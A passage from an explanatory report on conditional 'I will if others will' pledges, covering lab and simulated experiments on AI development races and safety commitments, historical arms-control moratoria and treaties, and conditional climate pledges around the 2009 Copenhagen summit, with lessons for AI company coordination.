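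Review affected targets and pledges more than contributions. Where it did raise average contributions, the effect was relatively small. Outside reviewers might similarly get AI companies to publish more ambitious safety policies without changing much of what the companies do.

Pledges work better when players can reject them. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018) models a process in which each party proposes its own contribution, and the pledges take effect only if the parties accept the whole set. In a later laboratory test of a simplified version, this process made groups more efficient in every setting tested. Conditional cooperators could use the pledges to find out, without risk, whether their partners were willing to cooperate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, by contrast, a player who contributed generously could still be let down by the others.

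Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* that a rule against ever reducing commitments has a harmful effect. Someone who can't reduce a pledge later has a reason to start low. An AI company might likewise promise a shorter pause if it expected that promise to become the minimum for every later model.

Fear of a disaster can partly replace enforcement if people know where the danger begins. Suppose that five players must raise 50 points to prevent a flood that would ruin them all. If the other four have given 40, the fifth player's 10 points decide whether the flood happens, so they are worth contributing. In an earlier experiment on climate negotiations, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation was strong when players knew the threshold but collapsed when they were unsure where it lay. When the threshold is uncertain,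 one player's contribution changes the chance of disaster only a little, so players are again tempted to hold back.

Nobody knows which AI model will be the first that people can't control. A pledge could give developers a definite line, such as a failed safety test, but that would help only if they believed the danger began there.

### A race between two players

A free rider in a public goods game keeps some extra points but doesn't overtake anybody. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added overtaking in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

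In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also immediately paid 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

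However, a player who won or tied after playing Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Players in the two riskier groups therefore had a strong common interest in safety. But a player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the race and expect about 99 units, even at the highest risk.

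From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, so their remaining findings are more likely to be due to chance.

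The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. For example, a player who has just chosen Safe and is about level with the opponent might have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent has also just chosen Safe. If the opponent has just chosen Unsafe instead, that chance rises to about 65%.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, threshold 0.05), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Averaged over all situations, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead. That may be partly because habitual risk-takers get ahead by taking risks.

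Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. It has only four strategies:

- Always choose Safe.
- Always choose Unsafe.
- Start with Safe, then copy the opponent's last move.
- Start with Unsafe, then copy the opponent's last move.

The simulation reproduces the main difference between the groups, with more Unsafe play at a 10% risk than at the higher risks. When success strongly affects which strategies spread, always choosing Unsafe does best at 10%, starting with Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying does best at 90%. However, the best-fitting version includes a lot of random behaviour. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the good fit is not evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

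The copying is more relevant to conditional pledges because it suggests that one visible breach could quickly lead to others, and that visible restraint might spread too. But these players could not make promises to each other.

### Simulated developers that can sign agreements

An earlier model by Han and colleagues does include promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and copy the strategies of more successful developers. Unsafe development is faster, but a developer who chooses it may lose everything it has gained.

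Before a race, two developers may agree to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and signing has a small cost. If one of them then cheats, the other can slow it down, at some cost to its own speed. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing. Developers can follow five strategies:

- Sign, keep the agreement and punish a partner who cheats. Race if the other developer won't sign.
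- Sign and keep the agreement, but never punish. Race if the other developer won't sign.
- Sign and cheat.
- Refuse to sign, but develop safely anyway.
- Refuse to sign and race openly.

The first strategy is very close to an "I will if others will" pledge backed by a penalty. Han and colleagues compare it with punishing all unsafe development, whether or not the developer promised anything. The result depends on how likely unsafe development is to fail. The figures below assume that unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development.

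| Chance that unsafe development fails | Better for the two developers | If all unsafe development is punished | If only broken promises are punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both unsafe | Cheap, strong punishment suppresses useful risk-taking | Open racers do best, and nobody punishes them |
| 33% to 78% | Both safe | Weak punishment leaves a lot of unsafe development | Unsafe development is less common |
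| Above 78% | Both safe | Safe development spreads | Safe development spreads |

At the first boundary, the extra speed just makes up for the risk, since 1.5 times a two-thirds chance of success is 1. In the middle range, both developers would be better off if both developed safely, but unsafe development spreads if nobody intervenes. Commitments help there because signers race against anyone who refuses to sign, so an open racer gains no advantage over them, while two signers both benefit from safety. But if punishment is weak, some developers can still gain by signing and cheating.

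Voluntary commitments therefore beat general sanctions when the risk is low and sanctions are effective enough to stop useful work, and in much of the middle range when sanctions are weak. The first advantage depends on what counts as useful in the model. Only the two developers' gains and losses are included, so a risky race can count as useful even if it would harm everybody else. This leaves out most of the danger from an AI system that might escape human control.

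In the model, cheating is also always detected, and developers punish a rival by slowing it down. People are often willing to punish. Fehr and Gächter (1999) found in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that players punished free riders heavily even when it cost them money and brought no material benefit. But few AI companies have a way to slow down a rival.

### From students to AI companies

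The Zurich students' willingness to match each other may come from a sense of fairness. A company's board could share that sense, but its investors may not reward it. Even if developers behaved like the students, goodwill would be a poor basis for a pledge that everyone must join. If each of seven developers had a 30% chance of being a free rider, the chance of having no free riders would be only about 8%.

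Reischmann's results depend less on goodwill, because a selfish player can gain by making a conditional offer. They are therefore more likely to apply to companies and states, if somebody can enforce the offers. His group sizes are also realistic, since there are only a handful of frontier developers. But in his experiment, a player who refused didn't leave the contributors worse off than before, whereas a developer that keeps racing may overtake those that pause.

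His players also had 20 rounds in which to learn, and they saw everyone's earlier choices. Results under conditional offers and simple choice differed mainly in the last ten rounds. For AI developers, ten rounds of six-month pauses would take five years, and they would have to find out for themselves what their rivals had done. The simulated developers have even more practice than his players because they can copy the winners of many earlier races, while real developers may get only one race to superintelligence.

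A closer test would let people sign conditional pledges in a race where they could fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to their game.

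## How have conditional pledges worked in arms control?

For about a century, governments have promised to limit their weapons if others did the same. The pledges that lasted mostly covered acts that other states could see, involved only a few states, and left participants little worse off if a rival cheated for a while. Most also required governments to give up something they didn't badly want, so the record is less encouraging for AI than it first looks.

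### The test moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It said it would consider itself free to resume if they didn't. The timing favored the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, while the United States was about to begin one. The Americans went ahead with theirs, and the Soviet Union started testing again in the autumn.

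In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop US nuclear tests for one year unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The year would begin on 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. He would then renew the promise year by year if the parties set up a working inspection system and made progress on disarmament. Britain made a similar promise.

The Soviet Union tested two more nuclear bombs in the first days of November 1958, after the testing moratorium had begun. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise not to test, but that he would keep to it for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. The moratorium would have collapsed in its first week if he had treated one breach as the end of the arrangement.

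The nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958 lasted almost three years, although the promises behind it became weaker. In August 1959, the Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. In December, Eisenhower let the American promise lapse and promised only to give notice before resuming tests. The two sides never set up the planned inspection system.

France had not promised to stop testing nuclear weapons. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet negotiators complained that a NATO member was testing while its allies claimed to have stopped, and warned that this could force the Soviet Union to resume. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, citing the French explosions and the crisis over Berlin.

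The French tests were probably more an excuse for the Soviet Union to resume testing than the cause. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told his scientists in July that testing would resume. He wanted to look strong over Berlin, and his weapons designers had new bombs to try out, including one of about 50 megatons that the Soviets exploded in October. Still, if a country outside an agreement keeps testing, any participant that regrets joining has a respectable reason to leave. An AI developer that wanted to end a joint pause could similarly point to a developer that hadn't signed.

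The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but needed almost eight months to begin a large atmospheric series. In March 1962, President Kennedy complained of the Soviet Union's secret preparations and said Americans knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

### Kennedy's promise of June 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He said the declaration was no substitute for a binding treaty, but he hoped it would help to achieve one.

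This promise was safer than the earlier moratorium because it covered only the atmosphere. Aircraft far from the test site can collect radioactive debris from an atmospheric explosion, so the United States could expect to detect Soviet cheating without sending inspectors. Underground tests were harder to identify because a small one could look like an earthquake on the instruments of the time. The United States therefore wanted inspections on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev suspected the inspectors would be spies.

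The promise also required little sacrifice in the short run, because the United States had finished its last series of atmospheric tests in November 1962 and could continue testing underground.

Khrushchev said in early July 1963 that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text in ten days. Their governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

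France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and China tested its first nuclear bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. Under the terms of Kennedy's speech, this would have freed the United States to resume atmospheric testing. The treaty had no such condition, though a party could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. None of the three original parties withdrew. They had already carried out hundreds of tests, and a few Chinese explosions did not threaten their lead.

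### Osgood's scheme of small steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, had published a plan for this kind of diplomacy in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state that wants to end an arms race begins alone, as follows:

1. It announces that it intends to reduce tension and will take a series of steps for that purpose.
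2. It describes each step publicly before taking it, and invites the other side to reply with a step of its own choosing.
3. It takes the first steps on schedule, even if no reply has come. The other side must be able to see them.
4. It takes larger steps if the other side replies, and keeps them small if it doesn't.
5. It keeps enough weapons to retaliate throughout, and responds firmly, but no more than proportionately, if the other side exploits its restraint.

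GRIT avoids the deadlock in which each side waits for the other to start, because the first step is unconditional. Only the later steps, which require a bigger sacrifice, depend on the other side's response. In the example with companies A and B, A's first step would be small enough that A would lose only, say, 0.1 instead of 1 if B ignored it.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that the events of 1963 were a partial trial of this approach. After Kennedy's speech, Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming American radio broadcasts. It also dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen. The United States then dropped its objection to restoring the full status of Hungary's delegation at the UN. The two governments agreed on a telegraph "hotline" in June and the test ban in August, and in October Kennedy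 approved a large sale of wheat to the Soviet Union.

Historians disagree about how much the speech contributed. Khrushchev had already agreed to hold the Moscow talks when Kennedy spoke, and the two sides had been discussing the hotline for months. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) places the test ban within a wider settlement over Germany, in which the Soviet Union's main aim was to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

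Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that Kennedy's speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt. He had rejected a very similar partial test ban in August 1962, so something had changed his mind by the following July. The missile crisis could explain this without Osgood's theory, but Khrushchev may have learned from the speech that Kennedy had changed his mind too.

The sequence of events doesn't show whether GRIT led to the agreement. If a shared fright made both governments want an agreement, GRIT may only have been a convenient way to reach one. In that case, a small gesture by one AI company would achieve little until its rivals were also worried.

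### Gorbachev waits for Reagan

Mikhail Gorbachev tried a much larger first step in 1985. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and promised to extend the halt if the United States also stopped testing.

President Reagan declined to stop testing. His officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a round of tests, and argued that the United States had to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The United States also had new designs to develop. Reagan invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American explosion, which addressed verification but not the request to stop.

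Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In December 1986 he announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

Gorbachev's offer had most of the features that Osgood recommended. It was public, easy to understand and low in risk for the Soviet Union, and he kept to it for 18 months even though the United States did not reciprocate. It failed because Reagan's government preferred continued testing to a halt by both sides, much as company A refused a joint slowdown when it expected to win.

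The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing helped with verification. In July 1986, American seismologists began setting up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. This showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitors on its territory. The two governments opened talks on testing in November 1987, and in 1988 each measured an explosion at the other's test site.

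### The American moratorium and the Chinese test

Gorbachev stopped testing again in October 1991, and this time others followed. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn, the US Congress passed a law that halted American tests for nine months and banned them after September 1996 unless another state tested.

On 3 July 1993, President Clinton extended the US halt on nuclear testing until at least September 1994, provided that no other country tested. If one did, he would direct the Department of Energy to prepare for more tests and ask Congress to approve them.

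China tested on 5 October 1993. Clinton ordered preparations for testing, as he had said he would, but didn't resume it. In March 1994 he extended the moratorium for another year, although China had not promised to stop. China continued testing until July 1996, and France carried out another six tests in 1995 and 1996, but the United States kept its moratorium.

Clinton could refrain from testing after China tested because he had promised only to prepare for tests if another country conducted one. This left him room to decide whether a response was worthwhile. The Chinese tests did little harm to the United States, which had conducted more than 1,000 tests to China's roughly 40. An American test would also have endangered the talks on a permanent ban, and Clinton wanted the ban more than the test data.

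The condition became important again in October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). Days later, Putin asked his officials for proposals on resuming Russian tests and said that Russia would have to respond in kind if the United States or another party to the test ban treaty tested. When each government promises to match the other, mutual restraint can last, but a mistaken accusation can also lead both to resume testing and continue it.

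### Parallel promises without a treaty

The largest reductions came from promises made outside any treaty. After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control the thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across the Soviet republics. A treaty would have taken years, and the Soviet Union might not have lasted that long.

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American withdrawals conditional on Soviet agreement.

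Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar promises and a few more, including the test moratorium. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. Together, these promises are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

By May 1992, Russia had brought the Soviet tactical weapons in the other republics back to its own territory, which was the most urgent aim. Bush announced in July that the American withdrawals were complete. Both governments had strong reasons to withdraw the weapons. The American army no longer needed nuclear artillery to stop an invasion of West Germany, and Moscow did not want to lose warheads to the new states around it.

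Less is known about what Russia did with the weapons at home. Yeltsin promised to eliminate the ground forces' warheads and large shares of the others, but neither side published a full inventory or allowed inspections. Western estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 differed by many thousands of warheads. Russia later said it had cut its tactical arsenal by three-quarters, but American officials have complained since at least 2004 that it never finished eliminating the ground forces' warheads.

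The disagreement still affects arms control. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, called Russia's larger number of tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". The lack of inspection made a fast exchange possible in 1991, but it also left later negotiators with a grievance.

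Bush also made a conditional offer in January 1992. If Russia and the other successor states eliminated all their land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the United States would eliminate its largest missile of this type, put single warheads on the others and cut its submarine-based warheads by about a third. Yeltsin was interested, and the two sides turned the offer into the START II treaty, which they signed in January 1993. They argued over ratification for years and never brought the treaty into force. The unconditional steps on tactical weapons took less than a year, but they were easier because both governments still valued their strategic missiles.

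### Conditions written into treaties

In the cases above, a leader could decide whether the condition had failed and how to respond, but some treaties leave less to judgement.

The Second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, the United States and France signed in March 1936, limited the guns of new battleships to a calibre of 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 naval treaty (the three signers, Italy and Japan) had not agreed to it by 1 April 1937.

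The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, on the condition that every party to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty agreed to the limit by April 1, 1937. Japan had walked out of the conference in January 1936 and refused to accept the limit, so it rose to 16 inches. This was an assurance contract that required everyone to join by a deadline. When Japan refused, the signers could use larger guns without breaking their word or accusing anyone of cheating.

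However, navies order guns years before a ship is ready. Britain needed new battleships quickly and had already committed to 14-inch guns for its *King George V* class, so it kept them. The United States had designed its new battleships to carry either 14-inch or 16-inch guns, and switched to 16-inch guns in 1937. Japan secretly built the *Yamato* with guns of about 18 inches. A signer that starts complying before the condition is settled needs an easy way to change course, as the Americans had.

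The treaty also had a clause for relaxing its limits on ship size. In 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building, the signers raised the limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. They did not learn the size of the Japanese battleship *Yamato* before the war, so the new limit was still too low to match it.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. When France, Britain and the Soviet Union joined, they attached reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts. The three states would observe the ban only towards other parties, and only until an enemy or its allies broke it. The reservations turned the ban into a promise not to use these weapons first. They were also hard to reconcile with the later Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states even to possess biological weapons.

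In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had large stocks of gas, but neither used it on the battlefield against the other. This may have been because they feared retaliation, or because many officers thought gas was of little use in a fast-moving war. Other countries did use gas against opponents who couldn't retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both Italy and Ethiopia had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol banning its use. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China. A threat to stop complying deters the other side only if it would suffer as a result. Similarly, a leading AI developer may not care whether a company far behind it starts racing again.

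The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. It enters into force only after 44 listed states ratify it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia in particular wanted the list to include India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test.

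The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only if all 44 states listed in it ratify, so each of them can block it. India objected to being listed and refused to sign, and Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed either. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Without these nine ratifications, the treaty is still not in force three decades after it opened for signature.

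States have mostly done what the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires, even though it has not entered into force. Since 1996, the only states known to have carried out nuclear test explosions are India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, between 2006 and 2017. The United States has accused Russia of conducting very small tests that are hard to detect, which Russia denies. The states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect also paid for a worldwide sensor network before they were legally bound, and the network detected the North Korean explosions. The ratification threshold kept the treaty from becoming binding, but the treaty was still useful because the main nuclear powers already had their own moratoria on testing.

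### Why some pledges lasted

Atmospheric nuclear tests are easy to detect, which helps explain why they were the first kind of test the superpowers gave up for good. Detection matters less when a government wants to get rid of the weapons anyway, as with nuclear artillery in 1991, but without it, doubts about compliance build up over the years.

The number of parties matters mainly when each has a veto. Three governments agreed on the 1963 test ban in ten days, leaving out France and China. A treaty that had to include them would probably have failed, because both were determined to test. The three governments could accept their absence because both were far behind in nuclear weapons.

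How much a state loses by being cheated depends on how quickly it can catch up. When the Soviet Union broke the nuclear test moratorium in 1961, the United States took almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing but still had the stronger arsenal. Eight months would be a much more serious delay for American AI developers, whose leads over each other are usually shorter than that.

These features do not guarantee success, as Gorbachev's first moratorium showed. They may also matter less than the successes suggest, because governments gave up atmospheric tests when they could test underground, and underground tests when they had already tested a thousand times. A company that stops training its next model gives up the product its income depends on. The closest equivalent in AI to giving up those tests would be Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

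### Russia's offer on New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was due to expire on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again.

When Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired, and the United States announced that it would do the same, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026). These parallel promises lasted three years, even though the United States was arming Ukraine in its war with Russia. But they only preserved limits that both sides had planned around for more than a decade.

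On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year after the treaty expired. He said this was feasible only if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" and avoids steps that would upset the existing balance of deterrence (Kremlin, *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council*, 2025). He said American plans to put missile interceptors in space could nullify the arrangement.

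The numerical part of this condition is clear, but the rest leaves a lot to Russia's judgement. The United States could have stayed below 1,550 warheads and still failed to meet the condition by continuing with missile defence. But the offer was easy to accept. Liang (2025) observed in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* that Putin did not require an agreement or even an American announcement. The United States only had to stay within the limits.

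Putin had not discussed the idea with Trump beforehand, according to TASS's *Putin did not pre-notify Trump about New START extension*. The White House press secretary said it sounded "pretty good", and Trump called it a good idea, but no formal reply followed. In January, Trump told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). He wanted a better agreement, probably with more countries.

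Trump mainly wanted to add China to U.S.-Russian arms control. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that true arms control was impossible without China because of its large and rapidly growing stockpile (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). China replied that the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. China is estimated to have more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). The pledge between the United States and Russia thus stalled partly because the United States was worried about China.

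When the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry said both parties were free to choose their next steps. Six days later, the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia's moratorium remained in force, but "only as long as the United States does not exceed" the limits. He also said he had reason to think the Americans were in no hurry to do so. His condition was narrower and easier to judge than Putin's, since he mentioned only the numerical limits.

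American and Russian officials had met in Abu Dhabi and reportedly discussed keeping New START's limits informally for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, then said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. The remark is odd because Russia was already doing something very like that. He may have meant that Russia wanted an American promise in return.

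Russia and the United States can't easily check whether the other is keeping to the limits. Inspectors stopped visiting in 2020 because of the pandemic and never returned, and the exchanges of data ended after Russia suspended its participation in New START. Both sides now have to rely on intelligence, according to *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* (Höller, 2026). Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't see how many warheads a missile carries.

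The quickest way for either country to cheat would be to add warheads to missiles it has already deployed, because both have spare warheads in storage and missiles with room for them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimated in May that Russia could in theory add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles and bombers, but described this as something Russia might do, not something it had done. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States started adding warheads first. Each side would still have well over a thousand deployed warheads to retaliate with, so a few months of undetected cheating would probably not be decisive.

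The dispute between Russia and the United States over the limits worsened during the year. In July, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, accused the United States of choosing an arms race by declining to observe the limits voluntarily, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the United States as unwilling to hold a dialogue in the current conditions.

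A change in American nuclear planning could help the limits survive without any agreement. The Pentagon was considering giving less weight to destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used, which takes many strategic weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), this could remove the justification for a larger strategic force, although the same Pentagon review favoured more options for limited nuclear war.

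Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 but announced no limits on weapons. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), they committed to "upholding strategic stability". The White House said the three countries would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The year that Putin offered ends on 5 February 2027, and he said Russia would decide after that whether to continue.

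## How have conditional pledges worked in climate policy?

Before and after the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, many governments promised larger emissions cuts if others made an effort too. There is little sign that these offers persuaded anyone to do more. Conditions have worked better for the easier task of bringing climate treaties into force.

### The European Union's offer of 30%

In spring 2007, EU leaders agreed to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They would raise the cut to 30% as part of a global agreement, according to Oireachtas (2007), a record of the Irish parliament. UNFCCC's *Quantified economy-wide emissions targets for 2020*, the UN list of developed countries' pledges from around the time of the Copenhagen climate summit, gives two conditions for the higher figure. Other developed countries had to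 "commit themselves to comparable emission reductions", and developing countries had to "contribute adequately" in view of their responsibilities and capabilities.

The offer had a firm part, a conditional part and a date, but it didn't quantify "comparable" or "adequately". In a 2010 presentation, Van Ierland took "comparable" to mean cuts in line with the 25% to 40% range that the UN's panel of climate scientists had suggested for developed countries.

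The pledges fell well short of that. In January 2010, Reuters (2010) reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had blamed "insufficient offers by the U.S. and Russia" in an informal paper. In May, the Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) described the conditions as "clearly not met". Commission staff had calculated that the developed countries' pledges, including the EU's, added up to a cut of 12% to 18% below 1990 levels. Without the EU, the same figures give roughly 9% to 13%.

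The choice of base year strongly affected these comparisons. The United States had offered 17% below its 2005 level, which was only 3.4% below 1990. But the EU's firm pledge of 20% below 1990 was only 12.9% below its 2005 level, so an American negotiator could argue that the United States was already offering more. Russia's pledge of 15% to 25% below 1990 would have let its emissions grow by at least 17.5% from 2005, because they had collapsed along with the Soviet economy.

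The EU also decided for itself whether its conditions had been met. In March 2010, according to a European Commission memo, EU leaders were "committed to take a decision" to move to 30% if the conditions held. EU leaders normally decide such things by consensus, so one reluctant government could keep the target at 20%. Agence Europe's *EU27 to return to issue of 30% greeenhouse gas emissions reduction target* (2010) reported that environment ministers postponed the question in June 2010. The offer was still open a year later, according to European Parliament (2011), but Poland, which relies heavily on coal, was the only one of the 27 member states that did not accept the text repeating it.

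Meanwhile, the recession had made the higher target cheaper. In 2008, the Commission expected the 20% cut to cost at least €70 billion a year by 2020. By 2010, it estimated €48 billion for 20% and €81 billion for 30%. The larger cut would therefore have cost €11 billion a year more than the minimum once expected for the smaller one, although companies also had less money to invest. The EU kept the 20% target. This firm promise was evidently not very demanding, since emissions were about a quarter below 1990 levels by 2019 and more than 30% below them in 2020, during the pandemic.

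Even a clear offer might not have persuaded anyone. The extra ten percentage points would have cut emissions by about 560 million tonnes a year, or roughly 1% of the world's total. That was little incentive for an American president, who would have had to get a much larger cut through the Senate.

The EU had made a similar offer before. Early in 1997 it proposed a 15% cut to encourage other countries before the Kyoto summit, but its members had promised cuts totalling only 9.2%, according to the Climate Policy Info Hub. The rest was to follow after an international agreement. At Kyoto the EU settled for 8%, so it never had to find the missing cuts. A party making a conditional pledge can offer more than it has planned for if it expects others to refuse.

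In 2014 the EU adopted a binding target of cutting emissions by at least 40% by 2030, which NRDC's *Europe takes first step towards Paris agreement* described as the first of the new targets for the Paris talks. It kept a condition in its policy on free emission permits. EU leaders wanted industries that might move abroad to keep receiving these permits "as long as no comparable efforts are undertaken in other major economies", as quoted in National Law Review's *Road to Paris 2015*. This is closer to a relaxation clause, because the overall target stands whatever other economies do, while their efforts determine how leniently the EU treats its own industry.

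### Other offers at Copenhagen

Several other countries made pledges with a similar structure. The table shows cuts by 2020, measured from 1990 except for Australia, which used 2000.

| | Firm offer | Conditional offer | Main condition for the higher figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5% | 15% or 25% | 15%: major developing economies substantially restrain emissions and advanced ones make comparable commitments. 25%: an ambitious deal to stabilise greenhouse gases | Stayed at 5% |
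| Norway | 30% | 40% | Major emitters agree on cuts in line with limiting warming to 2°C | Stayed at 30% and used foreign credits towards it |
| Japan | None | 25% | All major economies join a fair and effective framework with ambitious targets | Dropped the target in 2013 |
| New Zealand | None | 10% to 20% | A global agreement that meets five requirements | Chose a firm 5% in 2013 |

Australia's wording was the most useful because it included an intermediate target in case the international agreement was disappointing, but whether the conditions had been met was still open to dispute. In 2014 the Climate Change Authority, the government's official adviser, concluded that the conditions for going beyond 5% had been met. The government, which was trying to abolish the Authority, kept the 5% target. Having an independent body assess the conditions helps little if the party that made the pledge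 can ignore its conclusion.

Japan's offer depended on its nuclear power as well as on what other countries did. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its reactors, burned more gas and coal, and set a new target that allowed emissions about 3% above 1990 levels. Norway's own emissions fell by only about 4%, but it could keep its firm promise partly by paying for cuts in other countries. An AI developer has no obvious way to pay for another developer's pause and count it as its own.

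Canada promised to match the United States' emissions target, which depended on a climate law that the Senate never passed. The EU was also waiting for the United States, so the Senate's inaction held up several pledges.

According to the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, only Russia, Croatia and Belarus had raised their offers when developed countries submitted their pledges after the summit. Canada had lowered its offer. The United Nations' *Emissions Gap Appendix 1* estimates that emissions in 2020 would have been 2.2 to 3.1 billion tonnes lower if all developed countries had moved from their unconditional pledges to their conditional ones. This is about 5% of world emissions, and each government could decline to make its share of these cuts without breaking its pledge.

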